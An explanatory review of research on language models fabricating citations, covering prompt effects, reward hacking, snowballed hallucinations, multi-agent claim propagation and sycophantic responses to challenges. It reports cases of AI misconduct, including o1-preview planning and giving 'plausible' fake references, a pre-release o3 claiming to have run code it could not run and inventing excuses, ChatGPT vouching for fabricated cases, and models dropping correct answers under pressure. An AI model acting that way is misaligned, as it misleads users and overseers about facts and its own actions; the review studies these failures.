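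A rough calculation from the totals for all twelve checkpoints supports the same conclusion. Among answers that cited anything, the average number of citations rose from about 1.3 under the neutral prompt to 2.2 under the demand, and the share with at least one invention rose from about 49% to 78%. If each citation had the same independent chance of being fake under both prompts, the extra citations alone would have raised the share to about 69%. That would explain roughly two-thirds of the rise, or less if fakes tend to occur together. The rest of the rise would mean the average citation also became less reliable.

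Naboulsi asked for at least two citations and did not test a prompt that asked only for sources the model could support. Such a prompt might do less harm, as the research on forced answers would predict. He also asked for academic citations with authors and venues even when the question was about a court decision, which may be one reason the raw rate for legal questions rose so steeply, from 17.9% to 53.7%.

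### Permission to abstain

A single sentence that permitted uncertainty greatly reduced fabrication. Naboulsi says little about this result in his main text, but his appendix has the raw rates for all twelve checkpoints:

| Questions | Neutral | Abstention permitted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 11.4% | 4.7 points |
| Obscure but real | 29.4% | 8.2% | 21.2 points |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 13.9% | 41.1 points |
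| Research papers | 38.7% | 11.3% | 27.4 points |
| Medicine | 43.5% | 14.5% | 29.0 points |
| Case law | 17.9% | 7.7% | 10.2 points |

The first three rows divide the questions by group, and the last three divide them by field. The largest fall is for unanswerable questions, although Naboulsi writes that it is for obscure works. He also describes the models' abstention rate as near zero, which is hard to reconcile with his own counts. The share of answers that cited anything fell from 67.7% under the neutral prompt to 31.9% with permission to abstain. In some of the remaining 68%, the models may have answered without a source rather than admitted that they had none, but they clearly responded to the instruction.

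With the warning, the share of answers with citations fell by about half, while the share with an invented citation fell by two-thirds. Among answers that still cited something, about 35% included an invented citation, compared with 49% under the neutral prompt. The models were therefore somewhat selective about which citations they dropped.

Another part of the experiment suggests a possible basis for such selectivity. Naboulsi recorded the internal activity of the smallest post-trained Llama while it processed its own citations, and trained a simple classifier to separate invented citations from real ones. Given one invented and one real citation from questions it had not seen, the classifier scored the invented one higher about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. So this model's internal activity contains a fairly good signal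 of whether a citation is fake, and a developer might be able to use it. The result does not show that the model itself uses the signal, or that larger models have one.

Users may also lose real references when a model has permission to abstain. The total number of citations fell from 9,414 to 4,950, and Naboulsi does not say how many of the missing ones were genuine. His estimates also show that permission helped some checkpoints far more than others. Partway through the work, the judging model became more likely to label citations as invented, and in one of several tests a related change in its behaviour affected the abstention prompt differently from the other prompts. That is unlikely to account for the two-thirds fall in fabrication, but it makes the exact size of the fall a little less certain.

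The experiment did not test a prompt that asks for references and adds that having none is acceptable, which would be the most useful condition for someone who wants references. It tested abstention only with a prompt that did not request citations, and its citations prompt did not permit uncertainty.

Naser used nearly that combination in his audit of ten commercial models. He told them to cite only papers "you are confident exist", then in the next sentence asked for at least eight. When he requested the most important papers on a topic, 55.0% of the references failed his check. A confidence warning paired with a quota evidently does not prevent fabrication. It may still reduce it, but he did not test the prompt without the warning, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

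### What the audits can and cannot show

The main experiment tested only open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, none of them close to today's frontier. Naboulsi also ran an exploratory pilot on one closed model, from Anthropic's small Haiku line. In that model, unlike in the main experiment, asking for a longer answer increased fabrication more than asking for citations did. Compared with the neutral prompt, the request for length multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.3 and the request for citations multiplied them by 2.8. One pilot can't settle the matter, but it is a good reason not to apply the 28-point gap to commercial chatbots.

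Several audits of commercial models have counted far more citations than the early studies did. None of them included the same task without the demand for references, so they cannot show that the demand caused the fabrications.

In an early study, *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) asked the ChatGPT of the time 160 questions about farming and requested evidence in every prompt. Of the 450 references they received, 385 did not exist. Many of these named a real journal, with a volume and issue that matched the year, but the journal had not published the article there. ChatGPT gave no reference in 14 answers, often saying that it could not answer the question.

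Zuccon and colleagues also checked whether the sources supported the claims ChatGPT attributed to them, which the larger audits did not do. An agricultural scientist examined 50 references that existed and found that 39 gave no support, 6 gave partial support and 5 gave full support. Most of the references were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess from the topic. The model tested is now long out of date, but the results still illustrate that a source added to satisfy a request can exist without supporting the claim.

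Naser also collected answers without asking for references, but these don't supply the missing condition, because his control prompt told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. None of the answers contained a formal citation, which shows that the models followed this instruction. We can't tell from this what they would have done if the prompt had not mentioned citations.

His range of fabrication rates, from 11.4% to 56.8%, also needs some care. More than half of the citations he counted as invented had narrowly missed his threshold for a match. He had another model search the web for 75 of these borderline citations, and it found that 71 were genuine. If he accepts the borderline matches, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. However, the totals seem to include prompts in which the models chose papers from a list he supplied, which would make the rates look lower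 than they are for references from memory. By his strict rule, the two kinds of request for references from memory had rates of 55.0% and 74.1%, compared with 42% overall.

*GhostCite*, the audit of thirteen models, used an even stricter prompt, which required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a computer-readable format, ruled out an empty list and left no room for explanations. The prompt also called for "realistic and credible references", a description that a convincing fake could meet. Half of all the citations were invalid. Because the prompt allowed no way to indicate that a model couldn't recall enough references, the audit's rates are best read as rates under a fixed quota.

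Comparing the two audits does not reveal the effect of that quota, because they also used different topics and rules for matching titles. Either difference could affect the rates more than the wording of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher rate in Naser's audit (28.9%) than in *GhostCite* (14.2%), but Llama 4 Maverick had a lower rate in Naser's audit (33.5%) than in *GhostCite* (45.8%).

#### Demands for recent work

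In some audits, researchers varied the kind of reference they requested. Every prompt demanded references, but these comparisons can still show whether the kind of request caused a difference. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models about 144 claims from six broad fields. Their basic prompt requested one paragraph and exactly five references. A second version also restricted publication dates to a period ending in 2025, typically about five years long.

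The date window reduced the share of references that the researchers could verify, from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The models still met every requirement that a user could see on the page. They supplied about five references per claim, and at most 2.7% of references fell outside the window in any condition that had one.

Some references that could not be verified may still be real. Zhao and colleagues labelled each reference existing, fabricated or unresolved, and unresolved was often the largest group. When they checked 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. The true shares of real references are therefore probably somewhat higher than 38.1% and 11.9%, but the same uncertainty applies to both prompts, and the direction of the change is clear.

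In all ten models Naser tested, requests for recent advances produced a higher rate of fabricated references than requests for the most important and influential papers. The rates were 74.1% and 55.0%. In *GhostCite*, the share of invalid citations rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. The *GhostCite* comparison is weaker evidence because the model generated the dates itself and may tend to give invented papers recent ones. Experiments that set the dates in the prompt do not have this problem.

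The likely reason is that recent papers appear less often in the training text, or not at all if they came out after training. Users often ask for recent references because they want the latest evidence, but these are the references a model is least able to supply from memory.

#### Demands for more references

Asking for more references does not always make each one less reliable. Zhao and colleagues also asked for a survey of related work with eight references, covering several approaches to the topic. The verifiable share rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5, a smaller open model. Perhaps a broad survey lets a model that can recall many well-known papers cite more of them. The number of references and the style of the request changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

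*GhostCite* varied only the number of references requested and found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 in the share of citations that were invalid. This is compatible with the increase that Naboulsi found, because he measured the rate per answer rather than per citation.

Some models also seem to cite more selectively. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano produced about half as many citations as most of the other models from the same prompts, and they had the lowest fabrication rates under his strict rule. He suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confident. He did not test this explanation, and the lower counts could also come from a tendency to write shorter lists regardless of confidence.

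### Why post-trained models supply references they do not have

Naboulsi set out to test whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to represent. Under this hypothesis, training teaches models to look well sourced because raters rarely check. The rival explanation is that fabrication is a side effect of following instructions. A model that complies with a request for two citations without being able to check them will invent some, even if no rater ever prefers a fake.

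Both explanations predict that demanding citations will increase fabrication in post-trained models, so the main result doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing the stages of training helps a little. For the larger Llama, the raw fabrication rate over all four prompts was 9.0% in the base model, 28.5% after training on example answers, and 40.7% both after preference training and in the final release. The other two families showed a similar pattern. Much of the rise came before preference training, which fits the instruction-following explanation better, but preference training added to it, which fits the reward explanation. This evidence is indirect, because the example answers may have come from people or models that cited too freely.

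Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the truthful answer would often be "I don't know" and the incentive to invent a reference would be especially strong. But in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the increase for obscure works was, if anything, slightly smaller than for well-known ones. This counts against the idea that models fabricate selectively where the reward is greatest, though training rewards could still produce a general habit of supplying sources.

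To see whether a careless rater would encourage the behaviour, he built a simple scoring program that looked only at surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final OLMo model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance. A rater who rewards the number of sources without looking them up would thus favour the models that fabricate more. Finding out whether the actual training rewards worked this way would require training models with different rewards and comparing them.

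OpenAI's (2024) safety report on o1-preview, an early model that wrote out a chain of reasoning before its answer, contains a rare record of a model's reasoning before it invented references. After a long conversation about brownie recipes, the user asked for more references. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it could not retrieve actual web addresses, then planned to format "plausible ones". Its answer listed twelve references with links and descriptions, none of which existed, and did not mention the limitation.

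OpenAI found the case by having another model look for signs of deception in the reasoning and answers from about 100,000 artificial conversations. It flagged 389 answers (0.38%) in which the reasoning contained some evidence that the model was aware of giving false information. These occurred mainly when the user asked for references to articles, websites or books that the model could not look up. The percentage covers conversations of all kinds, so the rate among requests for references could be much higher. OpenAI also did not compare these conversations with versions that left out the request for references.

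The brownie case shows that ignorance is not always the whole problem. The relevant limitation appeared in the model's own reasoning, and one sentence disclosing it would have made the reply honest. OpenAI acknowledges that the written reasoning may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer. To the extent that it is reliable, it fits both explanations that Naboulsi left open, because the monitoring found no case in which o1-preview deliberately deceived a user except to satisfy the request.

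## How one false statement leads to false support

A model may invent evidence because it can't recall any, but it may also do so because something false is already in the conversation. Because each word depends on the text so far, including the model's own earlier words, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

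If a model's first word is a mistaken "No", the probability of every later word depends on that "No". Writers usually follow an answer with reasons for it and seldom retract it, so a model trained on their writing tends to continue with supporting reasons. When the answer is false, those reasons often have to be false too.

### A prime number with factors

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 said it was not, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no. They call the false factorization a snowballed hallucination, a false statement that a model uses to justify an earlier mistake but rejects when shown it alone.

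They expected this when a model answers before explaining and when the answer takes more steps than the model can carry out while producing one word. GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. If standard conjectures about computation hold, models of this kind can't determine in a single step whether large numbers are prime, so some of those first words will be wrong.

The experiment had three sets of 500 questions:

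- Is this number prime? (Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.)
- Has any US senator represented this state and attended this college? (Always no.)
- Given a list of twelve flights, can a traveller get from one city to another? (Always no.)

GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. Both models justified every wrong answer without being asked to. The researchers then asked the same model, in a new session, about the false part of each justification. On average across the three tasks, GPT-4 rejected 87% of these false claims and ChatGPT 67%. ChatGPT rejected from 37% of the claims about factors to 97% of those about flights.

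These figures may partly reflect a bias toward one answer, because each set of questions had only one right answer. A model that called every large odd number composite would get every prime wrong, whatever its ability. The right response to an invented factor or flight was always no, so a model inclined to say no would seem to recognise its mistakes. Such a bias can't explain everything, since ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors, but the 87% may overstate how well GPT-4 could tell false claims from true ones.

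### Reasoning before the answer

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut GPT-4's error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. The number of GPT-4 answers with a snowballed claim fell from 1,086 to 55 out of 1,500. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still involved snowballing, but the drop surely matters more to a user. The remaining cases show that an early slip in the reasoning can have the same effect as a wrong first word. In one, ChatGPT said that three flights left a city when only two did, and then made up the third.

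Giving the justification before the answer helps much less when the task needs less calculation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared both orders on a fact-checking task. Llama 3.1 was right 69.7% of the time when it gave its verdict first and 72.5% when it gave its justification first. For Qwen3, the figures were 89.5% and 88.0%. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), models had to support their answers with passages from a document. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it answered first, and the order made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5. Requiring a supporting passage at all raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points on two of the five datasets, so demanding evidence can help when the model has been given a document that contains it.

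Putting the reasons first also doesn't guarantee that they determine the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues told models to reason step by step about pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, citing different release dates for the same film to support each answer. By a fairly strict definition, this inconsistency affected 13.5% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

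Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model's internal activity already partly encoded the bias toward yes or no before the reasoning began, which is evidence against the idea that a question's wording simply changes which date the model recalls. They also found that more reasoning can produce more invention. Claude declined some questions for lack of information when it had a small thinking budget, but with a much larger one it wrote more and made up reasons for a yes or a no.

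A model can also settle on an answer without regard to the documents it has, then search them for something to cite, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. To measure this, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) took four words from a claim and inserted them into an otherwise unrelated passage. On two of four datasets, about one in seven cited sentences pointed to such a passage because of the inserted words. The rate depends heavily on the material, and was only 2.9% on a third dataset.

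### Do newer models still do this?

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave Zhang's three tasks to 14 models, the newest from the Llama 3 generation. They counted wrong yes-or-no answers but did not ask the models to judge their justifications separately, so the study does not test whether the main finding replicates. Other recent experiments test the mechanism more directly by putting errors into a conversation and measuring what the model does next.

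Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them add one or more of these numbers to a running total at every turn. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

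Reasoning before answering gave less protection in *Contextual Drag* (2026), by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues. They showed reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points, and on one set of competition problems GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's accuracy changed much less, ranging from a 1-point gain to a 6-point drop across four such sets, though each set had only 10 to 21 problems. Even when the researchers told models that the solution was wrong, accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks.

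The two results are compatible, because a full solution to the same problem gives a model more to copy than a wrong total from an earlier turn. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to an arithmetic puzzle and found that when models were shown a faulty solution, their new attempts resembled it more closely than attempts made without it.

The effect also appears in ordinary chat. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on conversations that already contained a wrong answer from the user or the model itself. Performance fell by 38% on geometry problems and 40% on programming problems. When a model always got a geometry problem right, the researchers inserted a random number as the wrong answer, so the mistake did not have to be one the model would naturally make. The tests were small, with 43 geometry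 problems and 50 programming problems that the model had already failed once.

Reasoning models show a gap similar to the one Zhang described between recognising an error and avoiding it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large models were almost perfect at identifying an irrelevant line of thought as unhelpful, but had trouble recovering when the researchers inserted the same text into the models' own reasoning.

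None of these experiments involved asking for references, so they support the mechanism but don't measure its effect on citations. The New York lawyer's conversation fits the pattern, since ChatGPT first argued his side and then supplied cases that agreed with it. But it might have invented cases just as readily if he had asked for them at the start. Testing this would require varying the order of the two requests.

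### When the prompt contains an invented citation

A false citation can also come from the user, a web page or an earlier conversation. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) built the FalseCite dataset to test how models respond to one. It contains about 82,000 false claims, such as a wrong year for the formation of the Backstreet Boys. Each claim appears alone, with an invented attribution to a random source, and with an invented attribution to a source that suits the topic.

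| Share of responses labelled as hallucinations | No citation | Random source | Suitable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

The increases are large, but they depend on what counts as a hallucination. GPT-4.1 labelled the responses without access to the web. Its instructions were to judge the claim when it could not verify a citation, yet in one of the paper's examples it marked a response as hallucinated because the citation was implausible. A response that only repeated an odd source could therefore count as a hallucination. This would inflate the rates only where there was a citation, and most where the source was random. The increases follow that pattern in all three models. GPT-4.1 was also only 75.2% accurate on a separate test of spotting hallucinations.

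*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) adds true claims and real citations. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, pairs both true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and also presents every claim without a citation. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A small model, Qwen3-8B, labelled each answer as a hallucination or not. Unlike the judge in FalseCite, it was given each claim's truth label.

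| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Change with a fabricated citation | Errors on false claims with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | +22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | +19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | +15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | +10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | +3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | +3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | +3.2 | Little change |

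Khurana and colleagues interpret the rise in errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure". The table suggests a different explanation for the first three models. Their errors rose most on true claims and fell on false ones, which looks more like a greater tendency to reject any claim when given a citation than like deference. Deference could explain why the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini accepted more false claims, but not why they also made more errors on true ones.

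The label is a single yes or no, so it leaves some doubt about whether an answer denied a true claim or accepted it and vouched for an invented source. The paper's figures also contradict its statement that every model had its highest error rate on true claims with fabricated citations. Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 42% on false claims with no citation, compared with 24% on true claims with fabricated citations. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 19% and 16%.

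Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so fabrication is only part of the problem. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. A citation in the prompt clearly interferes with a model's judgment, but the two benchmarks don't establish that it reliably makes models accept false claims.

### Passing claims from one model to another

Many automated systems divide work among agents (here, separate calls to a model, each with its own task). One agent's output becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so a fabricated claim can pass from one to the next without any user seeing it.

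In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through a chain of five agents. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted, and asked each agent for a "concise verified summary" without giving it anything to verify the claim with. After each step, they measured the share of statements that did not follow from the original claim. When all five agents used the same small model, the average share rose from 21% after the first agent to 31% after the fifth. With five different models, it rose from 6% to 59%.

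Much of the second increase came when the text reached Mistral 7B, the fourth model, so it may reflect one weak model more than the length of the chain. The measure also counts statements that contradict the original claim, including any sensible rejection of it. But in the chain of different models, the share of outputs that kept the claim and added information to it rose from 3% to 29%.

Cao and Dou then attached a record to each claim, showing its source, its evidence and whether it had support. The share of unsupported statements after five agents fell to 2% when the agents all used the same model and 3% when they used different models. This remedy is promising, but the agents also had to return the claim in a structured form instead of writing a free summary, which alone may have encouraged them to copy it.

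Longer chains don't always increase hallucination. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three agents refine an answer in turn, giving each one the original question and all earlier answers. They scored hallucination by how poorly an answer's claims matched a set of reference facts, combined with another model's judgment. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but a separate measure of factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the result is not clearly an improvement. These agents could draw on their own knowledge of the subject, whereas Cao and Dou's had only an unsupported claim to work with.

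Deliberately invented claims spread much further. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed one of six agents to promote a fabricated claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept notes, searched a simulated web and published articles there. When asked alone, the ten models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds of interaction, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. Acceptance averaged 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

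Some of this acceptance was reasonable, because the claims were about invented things and the only articles about them were favorable. Yu and colleagues cite a similar case from the real web in 2026, when paid services posted promotional articles for a smart wristband that did not exist and several AI assistants then recommended it. But plausibility can't explain all of the acceptance, since four Qwen models accepted an average of 82% of the claims that the researchers had designed to be impossible.

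In tests with two small models, removing the agent that promoted a false claim changed acceptance of the claim by less than one percentage point, because the agent's articles and the other agents' notes remained. A standing instruction to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance only from 84% to 80%. Articles refuting the specific claim reduced it to 57%, and a correction sent directly to every agent reduced it to 28%.

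## Challenging a model about a claim it has already made

People who doubt a model's answer often question the same model about it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they spot hallucinations. Some ask the same model to elaborate, give its source or say how confident it is. One student who asked for sources got some that did not exist. Another reported that a model had answered wrongly and then "kept digging deeper". Others had seen models apologize and contradict themselves.

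When a user asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation, two competing tendencies affect the model's reply, and neither depends on whether the claim is true. The earlier answer is part of the text that the model continues, which makes further text supporting it more likely. But developers also train models to please the people who rate their answers, and a model may treat doubt as a request for a different answer.

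### Four possible outcomes

A challenged claim is either true or false, and the model either keeps it or withdraws it:

| | The model keeps the claim | The model withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Doubles down on a falsehood | Withdraws a falsehood |
| True claim | Defends a truth | Withdraws a truth |

A user who doesn't know whether a claim is true can see only whether the model withdraws it when challenged. The challenge therefore helps the user judge the claim only if the model is more likely to withdraw false claims than true ones.

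Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are false. If a model withdraws 60% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones when challenged, it withdraws 42 true claims and 18 false ones. False claims make up 30% of those withdrawn, the same share as before, so a withdrawal doesn't help the user tell whether a claim is false. If the model instead withdraws 60% of the false claims but only 10% of the true ones, it withdraws 18 false claims and 7 true ones, and a withdrawn claim has a 72% chance of being false. Of the 75 claims it keeps, 12 are false, which lowers the share of false claims from 30% to 16%.

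If a share *f* of claims is false, and the model withdraws a share *a* of the false claims and a share *b* of the true ones, false claims make up *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*) of the withdrawn claims. This share equals *f* when *a* = *b* and exceeds *f* only when *a* is greater than *b*.

Most experiments record whether the model's second answer is right, rather than whether the model withdrew a false claim. A model that replaces one invented title with another has withdrawn a falsehood, but these experiments count it as wrong both times.

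### Doubling down

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, a case it had fabricated, was real, and whether the other cases it had given him were fake. It replied that all of them were real.

These assurances may not have misled him, though many accounts of the case suggest they did. In an affidavit of May 25, 2023, he wrote that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which implied that he had asked before a court filing. On June 6 he said he had asked only after the court's order of May 4, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted these shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith. The exchange is good evidence that ChatGPT would describe material it had made up as reliable, but not that its assurances led to the filing.

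The court itself had ordered the lawyers in April to produce copies of the decisions, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. The *Varghese* text cites four more decisions that do not exist and two that do not exist as cited. It begins as a wrongful death claim over George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused a seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The fuller evidence therefore contained more fabrication but was easier to recognize as fake. Castel called the text's legal analysis "gibberish", and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

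Asking a model how it reached its answer can lead it to invent actions as well as sources. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported on its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it told users that it had run programs, sometimes on a laptop of its own. In one conversation it gave a number and said it had tested that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, the model attributed the error to copying, and later said the original number was lost because it had closed the program. Transluce found such cases by writing some prompts by hand, having another model question o3 automatically, and searching the transcripts.

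One cause Transluce proposed is training that rewards right answers without penalizing guesses. Another, which applies particularly to questions like "How did you get that?", is that OpenAI's software removed a reasoning model's written reasoning from the conversation after each turn. The model therefore had no record of how it had reached its earlier answer, and the truthful reply would have been that it could not tell. A plausible story about a Python program looks more like an answer to the question, just as a plausible title looks like an answer to a request for a reference.

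*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how often five models repeated their own earlier wrong answers when the prompt included those answers as hints. With no new evidence, 84% of the replies that committed to an answer repeated the wrong one when the hint was tentative, and 95% did so when it was confident. When the prompt included text on the right topic that did not contain the right answer, the figures were lower, at 59% and 82%. The prompts suggested the wrong answer, whereas a user who asks "Are you sure?" casts doubt on it, so the experiment measures how often models repeat an earlier answer when nobody objects to it.

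### Backing down

Early chatbots easily abandoned their answers when challenged. In an example from *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023), a model correctly answered that eagles and young bears both have youth groups that teach skills named after them. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologized and said the opposite.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) put the same question to several models. GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 86%, and the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. GPT-4 admitted a mistake in 42% of cases, so it sometimes did so without changing its answer.

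*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) summarizes two other findings from 2023. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that models rarely improved their reasoning when they tried to correct it without outside feedback. The obvious explanation is that "Are you sure?" gives a model no new information about the subject to help it work out an answer it missed at first.

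#### Recent models

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated the test on much stronger models, using 200 mathematics and reasoning problems. After the model's first answer to each problem, they replied "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
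|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

Models respond very differently to being challenged. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro became slightly more accurate, while GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy held steady under the same question but fell sharply when the user flatly contradicted it.

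Saadat and Nemzer attribute GPT-5.2's losses to a tendency to treat doubt as a sign of error. But a model with that tendency should lose even more when a user declares it wrong, and GPT-5.2 had fewer than half as many losses in that case. Because the experiment used only one wording for each kind of challenge, it can't show whether GPT-5.2 has a general tendency or just reacts unusually to the three words used to express doubt.

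Other recent work suggests that GPT-5.2's reaction to mild doubt is unusual. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed only 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" When the user asserted something false, they changed 15% to 34%, and even o3 abandoned a correct answer in 18% of trials.

Models can also abandon correct answers about simple facts. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet. When the user replied that most people disagreed and asked if it was sure, the model switched to Venus, citing the supposed consensus.

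#### Doubt and information

A challenge often combines two things, such as saying that an answer is wrong and offering another. Tran separated them by trying different follow-ups on the same first answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that initially got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong.

| Follow-up | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
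| Request to answer again, changing only if sure of an error | 5 | 0 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| A challenge that includes a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| A wrong answer, stated without a challenge | 77 | 1 |
| A challenge that includes the right answer | 15 | 65 |

(Most of the 15 losses in the last row are errors of the automatic scoring.)

When the user challenged a claim without offering an alternative, the challenge destabilized the model's answer far more than it corrected it. When the user did offer one, the model tended to move toward it. Users' own guesses are therefore a poor way to test a claim, since the model is likely to adopt them whether they are right or wrong.

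The same pattern held when Tran reworded the follow-ups in 27 everyday ways. Other open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters also corrected far more errors when the user supplied the right answer than when the user only asked again. None of these models is near the frontier, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the best models may handle an empty challenge much better.

Tran took questions that models had answered wrongly twice and added one sentence from a relevant document to the conversation. When the sentence contained the right answer, four models corrected 67% to 76% of their errors. When it did not, they corrected at most 12%, and one model lost 70% of its right answers after reading such a sentence. A user who challenges a model with a source should check that the source answers the question.

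### When a withdrawal tells the user something

The counts from Saadat and Nemzer allow a partial test of whether a model withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, so it changed wrong answers at least 19 times as often. These figures rest on only nine changed answers, but the difference is clear.

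When challenged, GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers. A withdrawal would therefore be evidence that an answer was wrong only if the model abandoned wrong answers at a higher rate, which means at least 37 of its 67. It corrected 6, but the published counts don't show how many of the other 61 it swapped for a different wrong answer, so we can't tell whether it reached 37.

Saadat and Nemzer's overall score doesn't show whether challenging a model helps or harms its answers, because it gives one point both for abandoning a right answer and for correcting a wrong one. This makes the score the same as the model's average accuracy over the two turns.

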